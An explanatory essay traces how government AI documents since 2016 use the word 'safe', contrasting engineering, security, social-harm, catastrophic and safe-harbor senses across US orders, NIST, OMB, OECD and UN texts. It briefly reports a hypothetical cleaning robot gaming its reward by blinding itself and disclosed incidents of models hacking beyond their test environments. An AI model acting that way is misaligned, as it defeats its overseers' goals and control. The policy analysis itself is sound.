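# How governments have used the word "safe" in AI documents since 2016

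## What "safe" can mean in a government document on AI

Since 2016 governments have called for "safe" artificial intelligence (AI) in executive orders, national strategies, summit declarations, laws and technical standards. An early American example is Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Donald Trump signed on February 11, 2019. One of its principles is that the United States must "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies". The order's definitions section covers only "artificial intelligence" and "open data", not "safe".

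When a company wants to test a self-driving delivery van on public roads, the rules an agency should set depend on what "safe" means. If it means that the van's software works reliably and the van hits nobody, the agency should write driving tests and approve the vans that pass. If it means that no outsider can hijack the van, the agency needs cybersecurity rules, because a perfect driving record is little evidence of security. A reader who thinks "safe" covers discrimination would want an audit of whether the van detects some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others. Someone worried about mass casualties would have little interest in the van and would ask for tests of the most capable general-purpose models before release.

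In a fifth reading, "safe testing" means testing that carries no legal risk for the company, and the matching policy is a waiver. The White House budget office acted on something close to this reading in the memo its director issued to carry out the order. That memo, Vought (2020), *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, suggests that agencies allow "pilot programs that provide safe harbors for specific AI applications". It also directs them to promote AI systems that are "safe, secure, and operate as intended".

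The order's text supports some of these readings better than others. It calls for technical standards that resist malicious attacks, and it lists civil liberties and privacy among the things to protect, though under a different principle from the one on safe testing. Nothing in it concerns mass casualties, so a reader who finds that meaning there is probably drawing on a later document.

### Semantic drift

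Semantic drift is a change over time in what a word means. Linguists also call it semantic change or semantic shift (de Sá, Da Silveira and Pruski, 2024, *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change*). Some words broaden, as "cloud" did when it began to cover computing infrastructure. Others narrow, and *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "queen", which once meant a wife or a woman.

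A word can gain a new sense, or one of its existing senses can become more common. SemEval-2020 Task 1, the benchmark that Phan-Tat and colleagues examine, scores these changes separately. One part covers whether a word gained or lost a sense between two periods, and the other measures how much the mix of senses changed. The two changes usually happen together. Tahmasebi and colleagues' *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) gives the sequence as A > A+b > a+B > B, where A is the old sense, B is the new one, and a capital letter marks the dominant sense. If A is reliable engineering and B is the prevention of catastrophe, government documents could move from A+b to a+B without "safe" gaining or losing a sense.

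Different authors can use "safe" differently at the same time, so a change in who writes the documents can look like a change in meaning. Suppose a transport regulator and a civil rights office both write about AI for years, and each always uses "safe" in its own way. If the regulator writes eight of the ten documents in 2019 and the civil rights office writes eight of the ten in 2023, the majority meaning changes although neither office has changed its usage. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing documents from the same office, or at least documents of the same kind. It also helps to look at more than two dates because, as Phan-Tat and colleagues point out, a comparison of two periods can hide a reversal in between. Control of American AI policy passed from one party to the other in 2021 and back in 2025, so such reversals are plausible.

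Renaming differs from drift, in which a word stays in use but its meaning changes. On September 29, 2026, for example, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Five uses of the word

The uses of "safe" in these documents differ in what the harm is, who suffers it, whether it comes from an accident or an attacker, and who has to act. In the table, "frontier model" means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

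| Use | What harm? | To whom? | Accident or attacker? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering sense | Unacceptable risk to life, health, property or the environment from unreliable systems | Users, bystanders, owners of property | Accident | Developers, operators, product regulators |
| Security sense | Theft, sabotage, or harm that attackers do with AI's help | Owners of the system and the attackers' targets | Attacker | Developers, security agencies |
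| Social-harm sense | Discrimination, rights violations, psychological harm, harm to children | Individuals and groups, often minors | Either, and sometimes a system that works as designed | Companies that deploy AI, rights and consumer regulators |
| Catastrophic sense | Mass casualties or loss of human control over AI | Whole populations | Either | Developers of frontier models, national governments |
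| Safe harbor | Liability or penalties | The company | Neither, since the threat is legal | The lawmaker who grants the shield and the company that meets its conditions |

Safe harbor is the only use on this list that protects the company itself. The list includes it because it appears in the same documents as the other uses, sometimes a page away.

The remaining uses overlap, and authors separate them differently. Vought put discrimination under one principle and "Safety and Security" under another, so his scheme did not class a biased system as unsafe. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) does treat bias as a safety problem, giving the example of a medical system that resists data breaches but is unsafe because of its biases. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 puts at least three of the five uses under one principle, which opens, in the text govinfo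 publishes, with "Artificial Intelligence must be safe and secure". The lines that follow cover systems that function as intended, dangers in biotechnology and cybersecurity, resilience against misuse, and ethical development.

The catastrophic sense of "safe" is distinguished by the size of the harm, and it covers both accidents and attacks. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

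A newer kind of incident, in which a model reaches beyond its test environment, doesn't fit neatly into the table. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents by September 2026, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino reports that, under its terms, the companies should keep their models from hacking technical systems in unintended ways. The owner of the hacked computer sees an attack, while the developer sees a malfunction because no human meant it to happen. A rule against such behavior therefore concerns "safety" in both the engineering and security senses, and for a capable enough model in the catastrophic sense too.

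A document can also address safety without using the word "safe". AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) reproduces the White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress, which call for features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm among minors, and for limits on developers' liability for what third parties do with their models. In the proposals, "safe" appears only as part of "Safeguarding", so a count of the word would miss them even though they deal with two of the five subjects.

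### Safety and security in English

English distinguishes "safety" from "security", but many languages use one word for both. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy, in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), describes "safety" as preventing harm in general and "security" as protecting against an adversary, which is why people speak of aviation safety but airport security. The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both. French has more than one word, but the French title of the main international guide on safety in standards uses *sécurité* for "safety".

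Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that Alice wants to reach Bob intact. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob computes it again to see whether the two match. This catches accidental changes but not deliberate ones by Eve, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that Eve does not have.

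That is a good argument for keeping the words apart, as engineers have long done, but official documents do not reliably observe the distinction. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 defines safety broadly enough to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", which is largely a security matter under their own definitions. So when a government switches from "safety" to "security", the change of word alone does not show whether its concerns have changed.

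### The standards definition

Engineers have a general definition of safety that is older than any of these AI documents. It comes from Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who write standards. In the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Three further definitions give the phrase its content:

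- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.
- Tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

A safe product still carries some risk. The guide describes "safe" as meaning protection from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, and calls it a misunderstanding to think the word means protection from all hazards.

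Which harms count remains partly open. The list of three includes bodily injury but not discrimination or loss of privacy, and whether distress caused by a chatbot is damage to "health" depends on how broadly one reads that word. The guide also lets a standard cover only people, people and property, or people, property and the environment. Mass casualties are plainly harm, but the method needs an estimate of probability, and an unprecedented event has no accident record on which to base one. The qualifier "recognized" is also a problem, because people who worry about advanced AI worry most about hazards that nobody has yet recognized.

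The guide is even less clear about who decides what is tolerable. "Society" cannot vote on the question, and in practice the guide says risk could be assessed by either the committee that drafts a standard or the standard's users, such as the manufacturer. It lists several grounds for setting the tolerable level, including society's values, what is achievable, and cost-effectiveness, but gives no rule for ranking them. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), the IEC online dictionary's entry for electrical energy storage systems, adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

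In his memo on AI, Vought told agencies that they need not mitigate every foreseeable risk, and he counted as unacceptable any harm whose expected costs exceed its expected benefits. He also told them to compare an AI system with whatever would exist without it, and said that the rules should presumably permit the system if it lowers the risk. Another government could accept the ISO/IEC definition and still ban a system that Vought's test would permit, if it gave more weight to people who bear the risk without sharing the benefit.

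ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for the tolerable level of risk to be reviewed as technology and knowledge improve, so a safe product can become unsafe without any change in the meaning of "safe". A change in which products count as safe is therefore not enough to show that the word's meaning has drifted. The wording of the definition has also changed slightly. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

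The guide also advises against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds no information, and recommends naming the objective instead, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". Governments have ignored this advice. If they followed it, "safe AI" would rarely appear in official texts. They would have to write "AI that resists tampering" or "AI that does not encourage self-harm in children", and much of the dispute over meaning would disappear.

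### What force each kind of document has

A government commits to little by using the word "safe" in a document that binds nobody. An American executive order instructs federal agencies, within existing law and available funds. Executive Order 13859 ends, as such orders commonly do, with a clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. An order also has limited reach over companies. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before deployment and included a clause that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

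A later president can cancel an executive order with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. He later described it in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register, as his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". The same Code notes still include the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which only Congress can repeal because it is a statute, a law passed by a legislature. Statutes can also bind companies and be enforced in court, so their drafters have the strongest reason to define their terms.

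A national strategy states what a government intends or wants. The March 2026 framework consists largely of sentences that begin "Congress should", and its proposals have no legal effect unless Congress acts on them. A summit declaration is a political promise between governments. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union "affirm" and "resolve", but they also recognize that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. China and the United States could therefore both accept the word "safe" without agreeing on what it required.

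Bodies such as ISO and the IEC publish voluntary standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 needed approval from at least 75 percent of the national members that voted, but no company has to follow such a text unless a law, a contract or a purchasing rule refers to it. The 2026 White House accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

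### The rival accounts

There are five competing accounts of what has happened to the word "safe" since 2016. The first is that its core meaning held: "safe" AI is still AI that works reliably without unacceptable harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, supports this view for the research literature. The second is that "safe" came to cover rights, wellbeing and children as well. Psychologists call this gradual widening of a harm-related concept "concept creep". The third is that "safe" narrowed to mean preventing catastrophe, a change that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see in recent debate and regret. The fourth is that security and economic growth took priority over safety, which is roughly how the Center for AI Policy read the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The fifth is that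 governments never shared one meaning, in which case some of the apparent drift is only a change in who was writing.

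## The case that the core meaning held: safety as reliable engineering

In October 2016 the White House published two documents on AI that treat safety mainly as an engineering problem. Officials under the next two presidents revised one of them, and other technical bodies wrote similar definitions. If the newest of these texts still use "safe" as the 2016 documents did, then any change in meaning happened in more political documents.

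### The two documents of October 2016

The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is a general report on AI policy from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The report sorts concerns about AI by what a system does. The concern is "justice, fairness, and accountability" for systems that help make decisions about people, such as risk scores that judges consult at bail hearings, and safety for systems that control "physical-world equipment".

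The council also said that nobody should deploy a system without "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable, so that using it creates no "unacceptable risk of serious negative consequences". This is close to the ISO/IEC definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk, though the council did not list which consequences count.

The council says the main difficulty is moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where it encounters situations its engineers did not foresee. Its example is a cleaning robot from the research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot rewarded for a room free of messes might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. These are malfunctions that would cause about as much harm as a household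 accident.

To find a remedy, the council looked to people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. They know how to manage risk and write a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI at the time could be "as much art as science", and the council expected it to become safer as it matured, as older engineering fields had. In Recommendation 19, the council therefore asked AI professionals and safety professionals to work together toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

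Even then, the council called fairness and safety "related" at a technical level, because in both cases developers try to prevent unintended behavior and gather evidence that failures are unlikely. One of its examples is a photo-captioning model that labeled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla" although it had tested well on most photos. More thorough testing might have caught this, just as it might reveal that a robot breaks vases. But the council discussed the captions under fairness and the vases under safety, and it wrote separate recommendations for the two.

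NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, published the companion document, a strategic plan for government-funded AI research. The fourth of its seven strategies is "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", and the stated goal is AI that is "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". The drafters gave four reasons why this is hard:

- The system may work in surroundings with too many possible states to test.
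- It may go on learning after release, which makes its behavior difficult to predict.
- The goals that programmers write down may not match the goals they had in mind.
- The people who use the system may respond to it in different ways.

All four can cause an accident without anyone meaning harm. Much of the proposed research is also standard engineering. Verification confirms that a system meets its formal specifications, and validation confirms that it meets the user's needs. A self-driving van could meet its specifications but not its user's needs if the specifications left out snow. The plan's featured example is a NASA monitoring program that Lockheed Martin tested on a military transport plane, where it predicted valve failures. The company spent $70,000 on the test and soon recovered ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays.

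Two topics in Strategy 4 fit the engineering sense less well. One is attacks, which Strategy 4 distinguishes from accidents: AI in critical systems must be "robust" to handle accidents and "secure" against people who mean harm. The other is software that rewrites itself, which is covered in a closing paragraph and belongs more to the catastrophic sense. So the engineering sense was dominant in 2016, but it was not the only one.

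### Two updates and a plan that is still missing

The research plan is a good place to look for drift in the meaning of "safe" because three administrations have worked on the same series of documents on one subject. A change in Strategy 4 is therefore less likely to reflect only the differences between agencies, such as a transport regulator and a civil rights office.

Trump's first administration updated the 2016 plan in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). None of the nearly 50 responses to the government's request for comments called for removing a strategy. The update kept all seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry and others. It reprinted the 2016 text of Strategy 4 almost word for word, including the paragraph on self-modifying software.

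A new section on robust and trustworthy systems appears above the old text. Much of it concerns attackers, who can make AI "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing" by altering an input so that the system misreads it, corrupting the training data, or extracting private information from a trained model. The section also sets a strict engineering standard, that a system should do "exactly what it is supposed to do and no more". A list of recent government work includes guidance on automated vehicles and several research programs on defending AI from attack. The emphasis had shifted toward security, but the text was still about whether the system works as intended.

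The third version is the Biden White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. It borrows from a workshop report to define the two terms in the title of Strategy 4. Safety means guarding against any "new harm" that a system might cause, and security means keeping watch on the system's integrity. The plan says this usage is consistent with the framework that NIST, the government's standards institute, published four months earlier. This is good evidence for continuity, since a White House document tied its use of "safety" to a technical text.

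However, the definition is loose, because it does not specify what a "new harm" must affect. If a hiring program starts to reject qualified applicants from one ethnic group, that is a new harm, even though nobody is injured and nothing breaks. The document seems to include such cases, because its "Building Safe AI" section lists bias, alongside accuracy and functionality, among the "safety and security concerns" that large models raise. The same section mentions "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. By 2023, formal verification, test facilities and the checking of subsystems still appeared under this heading, but so did the social-harm and catastrophic senses of "safe".

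The technology think tank ITIF told the government that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration" (*Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025)). That description fits the 2023 text, with its attention to bias, better than it fits Strategy 4 in 2019, when a Republican White House reprinted what a Democratic one had written.

No plan later than the 2023 update appears to exist. In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite "the previous administration's" version. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) lists "AI standards, security and reliability" and robustness in changing environments among the research the government might fund, but does not use the words "safe" or "safety". That July the White House's AI Action Plan called the new research plan forthcoming and recommended investment in making AI interpretable,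 controllable and robust, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In late June 2026 the 2023 update was still the newest plan on the official list of federal AI research documents, NITRD's *90 FR 17835* (2025). In August *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House science office still owed an AI plan, which may be the new research plan.

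The 2025 notice supports only part of the case. Officials still asked for systems that work reliably, which shows that the engineering concern survived a change of president. But they no longer called it safety, so the notice gives no evidence about what the word meant.

### The executive orders of 2019 and 2020

Executive Order 13859 does not define "safe", but it gives some indication of the intended meaning by directing NIST to plan for technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". Like the 2016 documents, it deals with civil liberties separately.

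Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 13960, in December 2020. It sets out nine principles for federal agencies' own use of AI. One requires AI to be "accurate, reliable, and effective", and another requires it to be "safe, secure, and resilient". The sentence explaining the safety principle mentions resilience against "adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation", but not accidents. Respect for civil rights falls under a separate principle on lawful use.

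The order is therefore consistent with the engineering sense but does little to confirm it. Like the 2016 report, it keeps rights separate from safety. But it gives reliability its own principle, and its explanation of "safe, secure, and resilient" deals with attackers. That leaves "safe" with hardly any meaning of its own, so a reader could take it in the security sense without losing anything.

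### What the OECD added in 2024

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019. One of them, on "robustness, security and safety", is that AI systems should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions.

In May 2024 the member governments revised the principle. They kept its first sentence with one change and added two paragraphs:

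- The sentence now rules out unreasonable "safety and/or security risks" instead of safety risk alone.
- The first new paragraph calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.
- The second calls for mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity", where technically feasible, while respecting freedom of expression.

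They also moved two older paragraphs, on traceability and risk management, to the principle on accountability.

The paragraph on overriding a system fits the engineering sense, since factory machines have long had emergency stop buttons. It would also suit someone worried about losing control of a very capable AI. Information integrity is harder to fit into the engineering sense, because a chatbot that invents a scandal about a candidate may be working as its owner intended, and it injures nobody and damages no property. The OECD did not call such a chatbot unsafe, but it put the remedy under a heading that includes "safety". The sentence describing safe systems changed very little, but the principle containing it came to cover more.

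### "Safe" in the NIST framework

The clearest evidence for a stable meaning comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary for software developers, shows that "safe" is listed separately from "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". The other four characteristics deal with accountability, explanation, privacy and fairness.

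NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness published in 2022. Under that definition, AI systems should "not under defined conditions, lead to a state" in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". NIST also took a definition of reliability from the same vocabulary, under which an item is reliable if it does what it is supposed to do, without failing, for a stated period under stated conditions.

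A system can be reliable or safe without being both. A delivery van that often fails to start is unreliable, but it endangers nobody while it sits in the depot. A van that always keeps to a speed limit its designers set too high for a school street is reliable but unsafe. The 2016 research plan did not separate the two ideas when it described the goal of Strategy 4 as "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy" AI. By separating them, NIST kept the older meaning of "safe" and made it more exact.

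NIST could also place newer concerns under other items in its list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) counts "threats to civil liberties and rights" among the negative impacts of AI. In NIST's terms, a biased lending model therefore presents a risk and falls short on fairness, but it is unsafe only if it also endangers life, health, property or the environment. This is the best argument that the core meaning of "safe" held. As governments began to worry about more kinds of harm, the meaning of "trustworthy" expanded in the technical texts to cover them.

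The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called it "imperative" that NIST incorporate catastrophic and existential risks. The published framework names catastrophic risk as a reason to stop developing or deploying a system, but it does this in its discussion of how to prioritize risks, not in its definition of "safe".

The 2023 version is still in use, though a notice above the online text of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) said in August 2026 that a revision was in progress. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to certain topics, but "safe" was not among them.

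### An insulin pump under the NIST definition

A hypothetical AI system reads a glucose sensor on a patient's arm and decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death. The manufacturer's conditions of use require that the patient be an adult with type 1 diabetes and that the sensor be working.

If the software misjudges an ordinary dinner and prepares a dangerous dose, the system is unsafe under the definition, even if the patient notices and stops the pump in time. The definition requires only a state in which health "is endangered", so near misses count, as safety engineers usually want.

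Suppose the patient rolls over in bed and presses on the sensor, which gives a false reading, and the pump delivers the wrong dose. Whether the definition covers this error depends on the conditions the manufacturer specified. If "a working sensor" excludes one under pressure, the error happened outside those conditions, and the system may still count as safe. The OECD's wording is stricter because it includes foreseeable use and misuse, and it is foreseeable that a patient will roll onto the sensor while sleeping.

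Bias can make a system unsafe under NIST's scheme. If the developers trained the system mostly on men and it gives women dangerous doses, it endangers women's health under the defined conditions and is unsafe. If the doses are fine but the manufacturer sells the readings to an insurer, which raises the premiums of patients with poor control, those patients have a serious complaint, but under NIST's scheme it concerns privacy or fairness rather than safety. The same is true if a clinic uses the system's predictions to decide who gets a pump, unless going without one endangers the patient's health.

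An attacker who takes over the pump and orders an overdose endangers the patient's life, so the definition of "safe" applies if the defined conditions include attacks. But NIST also has a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient", for such attacks.

The definition also sets no threshold. Every insulin pump endangers its user a little, and a regulator cannot tell from the word "endangered" how much danger is too much. ISO/IEC Guide 51 handles this with the idea of tolerable risk. NIST leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept, so two hospitals could apply the same definition to the same test results and disagree about whether the pump is safe.

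The definition is hardest to apply to a general-purpose model. Engineers can write down the conditions in which a pump will operate, but no list of conditions covers everything a chatbot's users might do, from asking about cooking to asking about dangerous viruses. The definition does not exclude the catastrophic sense of "safe", since mass deaths are a danger to human life. But it gives little help with catastrophic risks, because the method depends on knowing in advance how people will use the product.

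### Whether the stability means much

One reason to doubt this case is that officials have had few chances to change the wording, so it would look stable even if people now meant something different by it. NIST has not yet finished its first revision, the OECD has made one substantive change to its principle on safety, and the research plan has had two updates, the first of which mostly reprinted Strategy 4.

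The three occasions when officials wrote new text are more useful to examine. The 2019 additions to Strategy 4 dealt only with robustness and attacks. The 2023 additions introduced bias and existential risk, and in 2024 the OECD added information integrity. Three occasions are not many, but on the two most recent, the drafters went beyond reliable engineering while still including it.

The choice of documents also matters, because research plans and standards are often written by or for engineers, so a search through them will naturally turn up the engineering sense. Even these documents use the word in other senses. The 2016 research plan calls for "safe sharing of data", which concerns privacy and confidentiality, and the report published alongside it describes creating "safe spaces" where companies can experiment with self-driving cars and drones.

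Another possibility is that political documents do not follow the technical ones. The National Science and Technology Council separated the two in 2019, writing that its update dealt only with research priorities and recommended no policy or regulation. Biden's Executive Order 14110 is a better test because he signed it nine months after NIST published the framework. The drafters knew the framework, since the order told NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI. Yet the order's long list of definitions has no entry for "safe", and its principle on safe and secure AI combines several senses of the word. The drafters did not have to adopt NIST's definition, so it could stay the same while the president used the word more broadly.

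## The case that safety widened to rights, wellbeing and children

Biden's executive order uses "safe" in several senses, which fits a broader change that two University of York researchers, Fearnley and Habli (2025), describe in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They start from a meaning close to the ISO/IEC definition and argue that the word has since expanded to cover injustice, catastrophe and milder psychological harm.

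### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016, using bullying as one of his examples. In the 1970s the word meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It later came to include milder cases, such as a single unkind act or an unintended one, which is vertical creep. It also came to include new kinds of case, such as adults shunning a colleague or people intimidating someone online, which is horizontal creep. Either can happen without the other, since online intimidation may be as severe as the bullying the word covered in the 1970s.

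Haslam wrote about harms, but later researchers applied the idea to concepts for preventing harm, including safety. When more harms count against safety, fewer systems count as safe and developers have more to prevent, whereas widening the meaning of "bullying" makes the word apply to more acts.

### Fearnley and Habli's argument

Fearnley and Habli judge how far the concept has widened against a baseline from safety science, the discipline that engineers apply to power plants, aircraft and cars. Its dominant definition, like ISO/IEC's, concerns unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They start there because many researchers treat AI safety as an extension of that discipline, recognized industrial standards use its definition, and the definition is clear enough to compare later uses with. The typical harms are death, burns and broken bones, but the baseline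 also includes severe psychological injury such as trauma.

Fearnley and Habli next argue that AI can cause harms that older machines could not, and that people stretched "safety" to include them. An older industrial system did a fixed job within known limits, so it could cause only certain kinds of damage. A chatbot can converse on almost any subject, adapt to its user and reach a great many people at once. Fearnley and Habli therefore deny that the change in meaning is "random semantic drift". Linguists would still call it semantic drift, because they use the term for changes that have a cause as well.

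Those who argue that safety has widened give injustice as their main example of horizontal creep, in which a term comes to cover new kinds of harm. The British government's AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit also included bias and disruption to labor markets.

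Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as horizontal creep, but this is only partly convincing, because the baseline already covers harm to health on any scale. It does not cover the concern that people might survive but lose control of their future, which Fearnley and Habli include under the same heading.

Vertical creep, in their account, lowered the threshold for harm to health from trauma to emotional wellbeing. They cite researchers who want to test chatbots for their effects on users' moods and mental health. Their only official example, the European Union's AI Act, is weak. The words they quote, "physical or psychological harm", come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The adopted law refers to "significant harm" instead, and neither version of the ban describes the forbidden systems as unsafe.

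Fearnley and Habli's argument rests entirely on selected examples. They did not systematically collect documents and count the senses of "safe" in them, so a reader cannot tell how typical the examples are. The speakers also change along with the date, since the baseline comes from engineers and most of the later examples come from AI researchers, advocacy groups and the British government. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety.

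Some support comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, reports that safety assurance has "grappled with the expanding scope of harms" in recent years, and that the arrival of AI made the shift explicit. Because this shift happened within one field, a change in who was using the word is less likely to explain it.

### "Safe and Effective Systems"

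The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper without legal force, sets out five principles for automated systems. The first is that systems should be safe and effective. The other four cover discrimination, privacy, explanation, and the option of a human alternative. The Biden White House, like its predecessors, therefore treated discrimination as separate from safety.

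The chapter on the first principle is broader than this arrangement suggests. In the White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, six examples illustrate what can go wrong:

- A model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients performed worse than its designer claimed and wore out staff with false alarms.
- Stalkers used a device for finding lost items to follow their victims.
- Software that makes people in photographs appear nude harmed the mental and physical health of those depicted.
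- An algorithm repeatedly sent police to neighborhoods that did not have the most crime.
- A social media platform's moderation system silenced Black users who had quoted racist messages in order to criticize them.
- Cameras in delivery vans penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost their bonuses.

The first three fit the baseline reasonably well, because somebody's health or physical safety is at stake. The last two don't fit, because a silenced user and an underpaid driver have been wronged but not injured, and a missed bonus is not really damage to property. The chapter also tells developers to focus on risks with "meaningful impact on people's rights, opportunities, or access", which are civil rights concerns.

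However, the principle covers both "safe" and "effective" systems, and the Blueprint does not mark which examples illustrate which word. The van camera may be included only because it didn't work. The phrase about rights, opportunities and access also sets the scope of the whole Blueprint, so its appearance in this chapter may have little to do with the meaning of "safe".

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the principle as a product of conventional safety science, even though it also addresses discrimination and bias. The recommended methods support this reading. The Blueprint recommends that developers test a system before release in conditions like those of its eventual use, compare it with the people or procedures it would replace, monitor it afterwards, and be prepared not to release it. An engineer in 2016 would have recognized most of these methods. The Blueprint applied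 them to a longer list of harms, which is a modest case of horizontal creep.

### Safety and rights in the budget office's memo

A later memo, which federal agencies had to follow, separates rights from safety more exactly. In March 2024, Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which instructed agencies to manage the risks of their own AI, especially risks to the public's rights and safety. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how the Blueprint, which Friedler helped write, fed into the memo.

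The memo puts rights and safety in separate categories. AI is "rights-impacting" if it significantly affects civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity or access to services. It is "safety-impacting" if it significantly affects human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A program that screens job applicants therefore falls under rights rather than safety, even if it is biased. This counts against the claim that "safety" had come to include injustice by 2024, at least in the part of the government that had to write workable rules.

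The same memo supports Fearnley and Habli on milder harms. Its definition of safety-impacting AI, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), covers "human life or well-being" and lists "harassment or abuse, or mental health" along with loss of life and serious injury. Suher Adi, writing for the software industry association SIIA, reported that it had recommended limiting the definition to the risk of death or serious physical injury. In OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which answers public comments on the draft, officials acknowledged complaints that the definitions could cover innocuous uses. They adjusted some of the language and the lists of examples but kept the two categories.

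The second Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 and merged the categories into one, "high-impact" AI. The new definition lists human health and safety alongside civil rights, privacy and access to housing. Friedler and Selbst find that it covers largely the same systems as before. The officials had found a broad category useful but did not call it "safety".

### The UN resolution of March 2024

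The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) probably has the broadest definition in an official text. According to the UN record, the United States introduced the resolution and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

Under the resolution, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI means non-military systems that meet nine conditions throughout their life cycle. They must be "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented toward sustainable development, and responsible. Only "reliable" clearly comes from engineering. The definition omits injury, damage and attackers, although the UN General Assembly mentions accidents and malicious actors in a later list of risks.

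This is far from NIST's definition. Suppose the insulin pump always delivers the right dose, but nobody can explain how its software chooses one, and only patients in rich countries can get it. NIST would have no reason to call the pump unsafe, because it endangers nobody who uses it. Under the resolution, it would fail on explainability and perhaps on inclusion.

The resolution is weaker evidence of widening than it looks, because the Assembly defined the three adjectives as a single phrase. The text does not assign explainability to "safe" rather than to "trustworthy", and in NIST's framework, explanation, privacy and fairness are all parts of trustworthiness. A delegate could have accepted the whole list and still thought that "safe" meant free from accidents. The resolution is better evidence that "safe" had become part of a slogan. Biden had used the same three adjectives in the title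 of his executive order five months earlier, and neither document explains what "safe" added to the other two.

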